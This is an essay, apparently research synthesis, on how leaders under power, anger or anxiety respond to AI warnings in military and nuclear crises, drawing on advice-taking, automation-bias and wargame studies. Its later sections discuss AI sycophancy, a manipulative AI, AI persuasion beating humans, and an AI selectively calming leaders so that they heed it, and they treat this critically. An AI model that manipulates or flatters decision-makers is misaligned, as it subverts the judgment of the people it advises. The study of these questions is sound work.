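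A real crisis would combine several of these conditions. A frightened leader with ten minutes left might lose confidence in the plan but have no time to consider an alternative. Conflict theory predicts that he will seize on whatever seems to offer quick relief, which could be either heeding the AI's warning or giving the order.

### Power

The leader's position is likely to make them give the warning less weight. In one experiment from *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. To produce a feeling of power, the researchers then asked some of them to write about a time when they had power over others. Some others wrote about a time when they lacked it, and the rest wrote about their recent meals. Everyone then saw estimates presented as another person's, which were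 actually the correct values rounded to the nearest dollar.

People who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for those who wrote about meals and 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power. Feeling powerful therefore seems to have reduced the use of advice. Feeling powerless did not clearly increase it, since the last two figures do not differ reliably.

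In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees and saw real estimates by earlier students, some of which were inaccurate. Students who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, and those who had written about lacking power gave it 0.25. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .086). Both groups would have done better by always averaging their own estimates with the advice, the high-power group by $1,542 and the low-power group by $498, and this difference is clearer (p = .013).

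A few minutes of writing can hardly reproduce the experience of running a government. The survey of 208 professionals by See and colleagues is closer to real working life, but its link between power and taking less advice was weak and statistically significant only with controls. The co-workers who rated these professionals tended to describe people who took advice as good leaders. A minister who fears that listening to an objection will look weak may therefore be wrong, at least about how colleagues see it.

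The same article includes a study of 63 students in which neither general good or bad mood nor any single feeling measured, including anxiety and frustration, predicted how much advice they used. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.25. It also measured everyday moods, which are probably much milder than what a leader feels after an attack.

See and her co-authors suggest that power might reduce the use of advice even more when people have publicly committed to an answer. They did not test this. They also suggest testing yes-or-no decisions, because all their experiments used estimates.

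### Whether a machine adviser makes a difference

Effects that depend on people's confidence in themselves should carry over from human advisers to machines. If power makes a prime minister surer of his plan, he has less reason to take advice from any adviser. It is less certain that effects that depend on trust in another person will carry over. Anger reduces the use of advice, and the proposed reason is that people angry at one person become suspicious of others, but a leader may not think of software as a person with motives.

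*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides evidence on self-confidence from an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures and learned how many they got right. Then they judged ten more, partly obscured, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most of these judgments, they received a recommendation and could change their answer.

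The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

People who got none of the five practice pictures right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. When the advice came from a fully trained human analyst, the rate was about 24% regardless of practice score. Confident people may therefore be more willing to disregard an AI than a qualified human expert. But practice scores reflect skill as well as confidence, and skilled people have good reason to keep their answers.

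The same experiment suggests that trust matters for machines too. Participants with above-average trust in AI followed the fully trained AI noticeably more often than the one still in testing. The difference was smaller among those with below-average trust. If anger lowered a leader's trust in AI, he might then pay less attention to evidence that the system was reliable, which is the mistake the angry prime minister makes in the example. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing general attitudes and did not try to change them.

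People can also suspect a machine of bad motives, or at least talk as if they do. About 36% of the participants agreed that they found AI "sinister", and 39% thought organizations use it unethically. An angry leader might distrust the AI as the voice of the company that built it, or of officials who opposed the plan. A leader who sees it as a measuring instrument might be no more suspicious of it when angry than when calm.

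None of the studies of AI advice described here made some participants angry or anxious while leaving others calm. A comparison of military cadets with the public, run in 2025 and published in 2026, put people under time pressure but did not measure their emotions. The claim that the effects of anger and anxiety extend to AI advisers is therefore still an inference.

### Friend or foe

Air defence disasters have happened both when people followed a machine that was wrong and when they rejected one that was right. In 2003, errors in the US Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings.

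In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The paper takes the case from *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). It is among the closest real cases to a leader ignoring an AI's objection. But correct information on a screen is easier to overlook than a direct recommendation not to fire, and one disaster cannot show how often crews reject correct output.

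In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If they changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

When a person calls an aircraft hostile and an AI then labels it friendly, the AI is in effect advising them not to fire. The 23% combines these cases with the reverse, in which the AI labels an aircraft hostile after the person has called it friendly. A separate figure for people who had chosen "hostile" would be closer to a test of cautionary advice, but they would still only be reconsidering a judgment made seconds earlier about a picture, with nobody's life at risk.

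For their 2026 paper, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the public changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9% of the time. The AI was wrong in about half of these rounds, and in those the rates were roughly 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

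For cautionary advice, how often people reject an AI that is right matters more. The paper puts this at about 45% of rounds for both groups, which is hard to accept. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four-ninths of them, there should be about 1,560 rounds with an AI. The paper bases its percentages for the public on 1,592 rounds, so it seems to have counted every round with an AI, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant.

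The adviser's training also mattered more to the cadets than to the public. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was fully trained, and 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. These rates are about half the overall rates elsewhere in the paper, for reasons that are unclear, so the contrast between the groups is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

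West Point's training may explain the difference, but the paper does not establish this. The cadets got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were still less likely to follow wrong advice after statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

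### Advice to kill and advice to launch

Two other projects studied AI advice about whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants briefly saw eight photographs marked friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to attack individual targets. After each choice, an AI gave a second opinion. According to UC Merced, Holbrook's university, participants knew the AI could be wrong but not that its advice was random.

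The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that two-thirds of the participants let the AI influence their decisions. UC Merced adds that people's first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. A fall that large is puzzling because, if random advice is right half of the time, people would drop from 70% to 50% overall only by following all of it. The lower figure may cover only the cases in which the AI disagreed with them.

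These participants did have an intended action, and the AI sometimes objected to it. It could advise them to spare someone they had meant to kill or to kill someone they had meant to spare, and only advice to spare is cautious. Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. The pictures may have made people anxious about killing innocents, and so more willing to accept advice to hold fire. Testing that would require a group that had not seen the pictures, and separate results for the two kinds of objection.

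In an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarizes in *AI-nuclear integration*, 113 people acted as the American decision-maker in five nuclear crises with North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but an AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

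| What participants had | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| An AI that had made one serious error in the first four crises | 9.1% |

The groups were small, and the percentages are consistent with 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people. Tao also had no group with a human adviser, so participants might have followed a trusted colleague just as readily.

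The AI in this experiment urged people to act, and they had not already chosen to wait, so the result does not show how often people would follow advice to hold back. An AI that advised holding back might have similar influence if it had a reliable record. But most people without an AI did not launch, and it may be harder to talk someone out of a strike they have already decided on than to talk an undecided person into one.

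The AI's earlier error was a false alarm. It had rated a crisis as very dangerous when the indicators clearly suggested otherwise, and that one mistake was enough to remove its influence. Tao regards this as a useful way to train people not to trust AI blindly, but it could seriously handicap an AI that gives warnings. In the example of the 1,000 plans, 190 of the 230 warnings are false alarms, yet heeding all of them is worthwhile when delays do little harm. A leader who judged the system by its first few mistakes would start ignoring useful warnings.

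A prime minister would also find it hard to learn how good the warnings are. Tao's participants found out after each crisis whether the AI had been right, but a prime minister who cancels an operation because of a warning may never learn whether it would have gone wrong. If he ignores the warning and nothing happens, which is the usual outcome in the example, he will remember it as a false alarm.

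Tao suggests that officials might rely on AI less in a real crisis, because they would probably check its assessment more carefully when millions of lives were at stake. They might also rely on it more, because they would be under more stress, would face far more data than they could read, and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four trials.

### Wargames

Wargames resemble government decision-making more closely than surveys do, because players have roles, orders and opponents. In much of this research so far, AI has been a player. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament between language models in simulated nuclear crises. The paper predicts that AI will become more involved in urgent strategic decisions such as choosing targets and assessing the risk of escalation, but the tournament tested how models behave, not how leaders respond to them. In *How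 AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) use an imagined meeting with the US president, rather than an experiment, to consider AI's effects on the speed of decisions, officials' perceptions and groupthink.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players received the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, then recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half, the president used the weapon whatever the players had recommended, and a misfire caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The designers had scripted the president's decision, so no player had to decide whether to take the advice.

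## How the timing and wording of a warning affect its reception

Whoever sets up an AI adviser can decide when it objects, how often and in what words, even though they cannot call off a race or extend an ultimatum. It is best for the AI to object before a leader has settled on a plan, while he still has time to change his mind. But some dangers become clear only once the plan is complete. Researchers have tested several ways to help people use late advice, most of which take seconds or minutes, but they have seldom tested them on warnings.

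### Warning less often

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision, and others on only some decisions, picked at random. The occasional advice was no better, but people who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of it, while other people tended to accept less.

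Self-described experts who received advice for every decision accepted less of it as the session went on, even though all the advice was sound and nobody learned whether their decisions had been right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. A prime minister with years in office probably resembles these experts.

Fewer warnings would also save time. In the example of 1,000 plans, a stricter threshold for warnings would remove some of the 190 false alarms, but it would also let more dangerous plans through. A leader might also take the AI's silence as approval, which would be a mistake for the 10 dangerous plans it already misses.

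### Telling people where a feeling comes from

A one-sentence reminder that a feeling has nothing to do with the decision may do more to correct for anger than for good feelings. In Schwarz and Clore's 1983 study, this kind of reminder stopped bad moods from lowering people's satisfaction with their lives but had little effect on people in good moods. Similarly, Dunn and Schweitzer's message about film clips raised trust after the harassment scene but hardly changed it after the comedy.

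Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté tested the effect of such a reminder on risk taking in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research on Emotion From Psychological Science*, they made some participants anxious by telling them they would have to give a speech on video, while others only had to prepare a grocery list. Anxiety made people who were poor at understanding emotions more cautious. In a second experiment, telling these people why they were anxious removed the effect.

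The reminder made anxious people bolder. If a prime minister's nerves came from something unrelated to the attack, telling him so might make him more likely to go ahead. A reminder also can't help when the decision itself causes the emotion.

Another approach is to rename the feeling. Brooks (2014) had 140 students say either "I am excited" or "I am calm" before a short speech. Those who said they were excited felt more excited, though no less anxious, and observers rated them more persuasive, competent, confident and persistent.

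Poynter and Pasqualini (2025), in *Getting Excited About Public Speaking*, repeated the experiment with 74 students. Again, those who said they were excited felt more excited (3.12 out of 7, against 2.46). But observers who did not know what the students had said rated the two groups almost equally, such as 5.25 and 5.28 for persuasiveness. The study had about a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones on confidence and persuasiveness, but only 60% for competence. It is therefore fairly good evidence against the first two effects and weak evidence against the third.

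Neither experiment measured the use of advice. Saying three words takes almost no time, but it could make a warning less effective. Brooks thinks excitement makes people see an opportunity instead of a threat, and a leader about to order an attack may already see too much opportunity in it.

### Making people stop and think

Some interfaces require people to think before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One interface showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked to see it. Another made them answer before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

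| | No AI | AI with an explanation | Interfaces that force thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three interfaces reduced overreliance but did not clearly improve accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion came with an explanation, and about 67% if the interface also forced them to think. The interfaces may have made people follow the AI's advice less often whether it was right or wrong, which would be a drawback when a warning is sound.

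Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they helped least among people who dislike effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can harm performance and trust.

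If a leader already has a plan, it would make more sense to force them to think about the plan than about the warning. Doctors do something similar when they use a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases does.

A government could agree on a pause or a second opinion while everyone is calm. Suppose each warning from the AI triggers an hour's pause at a cost of 1 unit, after which the prime minister decides freely. Suppose also that the pause leads him to wait the full day after an extra share *s* of warnings, whether they are right or wrong, and that each of these delays costs 10 units. Over the 230 warnings, the rule would gain

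4,000*s* − 2,300*s* − 230

units, so it is worthwhile if *s* is above about 14%. If the pause applied to all 1,000 plans, it would cost 1,000 units instead of 230, and *s* would have to be above 59%. When a close rival raises the cost of a full delay to 25 units, the rule does harm at any value of *s*, because heeding these warnings is then a mistake.

Under a rule of this kind, nobody has to tell an angry person that they are angry, but the person it restrains can often waive it. A second opinion adds little if the new adviser relies on the same intelligence, and it takes longer than an hour's silence if that adviser has to study the plan. George's multiple advocacy reduces this delay by involving the second adviser from the start.

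### Reasons, confidence and alternatives

A warning without a reason is quick to read but easy to dismiss. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 43% of the time. They spent about four times as long on their final choice when the AI gave a written reason as when it gave none, but half of all final choices took less than six seconds.

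For people without experience of AI, a written reason multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 22. For people with experience, it multiplied the odds by about 1.8. But the reasons did little to help inexperienced people tell good suggestions from bad. With a written reason, they switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Experienced people switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

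This analysis was exploratory. Spillner and colleagues ran the groups with written reasons in a later round and with a different AI model, so the reasons may not account for all of the difference. Participants who had spent longer on their first choice switched less often, which suggests that people may be less likely to heed a warning against a plan that took weeks to prepare.

A reason is more useful if the leader can check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. An official could check the claim "The operation would cut power to two hospitals" with a telephone call, but would need much longer to assess a long argument about how the attacker might respond.

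In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's answer. They varied the answers' detail and tone. Some answers contained one fact and one source, while others contained several of each, with statistics. The AI either hedged, stated its view plainly or insisted it was certain.

The odds that people would reverse their view were about 2.4 times higher when the AI gave more detail, and about 2.1 times higher when it stated its view plainly rather than hedging. Insisting on certainty made no clear difference. People moved away from the AI's position 23% of the time when it hedged and 18% when it spoke plainly. They also misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, so a warning should probably begin with its recommendation.

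These results create a problem for an honest adviser. In the earlier example, only about one in six warned plans would end in disaster. An AI that said "this plan will end in disaster" might persuade more people than one that said "it might", but it would usually be wrong. It could instead say, "About one in six plans like this ends in disaster," which is plain and accurate. Wu and colleagues varied the AI's tone, not the probabilities it gave, so their experiment does not show whether people would treat the one-in-six warning as a plain statement or as a hedge.

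Conflict theory suggests that a warning should also include a safer alternative. Neither of these experiments tested this, but an alternative can change the decision even of a leader who is thinking clearly. Suppose a rival raises the loss from waiting to 25 units, more than the 17.4 units that waiting saves. If attacking only half the targets would remove 60% of the danger, it would save about 10.4 units and lose 5, for a net gain of about 5.4. The prime minister would be right to reject the delay and accept the smaller attack. The alternative has to be ready when the warning arrives, because working it out afterwards could take longer than the delay he has refused.

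### Frightening or flattering a leader

Advisers can use most of these methods to promote bad warnings as well as good ones. Gino and Schweitzer noted that advisers who understand other people's emotions could choose favourable moments and "manipulate circumstances" to gain influence. They suggested that an adviser could make someone grateful by getting them to reflect on their good fortune, although a gift might backfire if it looked like an attempt to win favour.

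A capable AI may be able to influence people strongly without manipulating their emotions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in conversations mostly about British policy. It measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted about something neutral.

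| Persuader | Increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

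The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A prime minister with two minutes to read would probably impose a similar limit, but an adviser as persuasive as a champion debater could still have considerable influence.

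Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline offers little protection in a crisis, because a leader may give an order within minutes. However, nobody in these conversations had to give up a plan of their own, and an experienced leader might be harder to persuade.

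Fear is a less dependable way to make someone comply. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute reviewed 68 samples with 9,544 people in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, and they call it a common finding that fear and anxiety reduce risk taking. But in a race, a frightened leader may think that waiting is the greater risk. If the 2012 experiments are right, anxiety would also make the leader worse at telling a good adviser from a bad one.

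Flattery is more likely to support the leader's plan than a warning against it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to treat whatever users had done about a personal problem as reasonable and morally acceptable. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence. An AI that behaved this way with a prime minister would approve the attack, and a warning label might not reduce its influence on him.

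People also seem to pay more attention to what an adviser recommends than to the adviser's intentions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people dealing with a manipulative AI challenged its advice about six times as often as its intentions, and those who noticed the manipulation did not always resist it. The paper recommends that when a user refuses or asks for balance, the system should present competing views or hand the conversation to an AI without the same incentive.

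### Whether to calm the leader

The case for calming a leader is strongest when his emotion is unrelated to the decision. If a quarrel at home has made him distrust everyone, he would presumably want to know that it is affecting his judgment of the AI. Telling him so gives him accurate information and leaves the decision to him. But a soothing tone, or a warning timed for when he feels grateful, may influence him without his noticing.

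The case against managing a leader's emotions is stronger when they come from the decision itself. Côté told the Rotman School of Management that anxiety about a decision may signal a need for caution, and anger at an attacker can also be justified. An adviser who removed these feelings could remove part of the leader's reason for acting or holding back. A calm leader may also ignore a warning, since conflict theory predicts that people who feel safe will do so.

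An adviser also has an incentive to be selective about which emotions it addresses. If anger makes leaders reject warnings and anxiety makes them comply, an AI trying to get its warnings heeded would calm angry leaders and leave anxious ones alone. It would be fairer for the AI to point out emotions unrelated to the decision whichever way they pushed the leader, and only if the leader had agreed to this beforehand. The AI would then have to tell an anxious prime minister that his nerves had another cause, even if that made him more likely to reject its warning.
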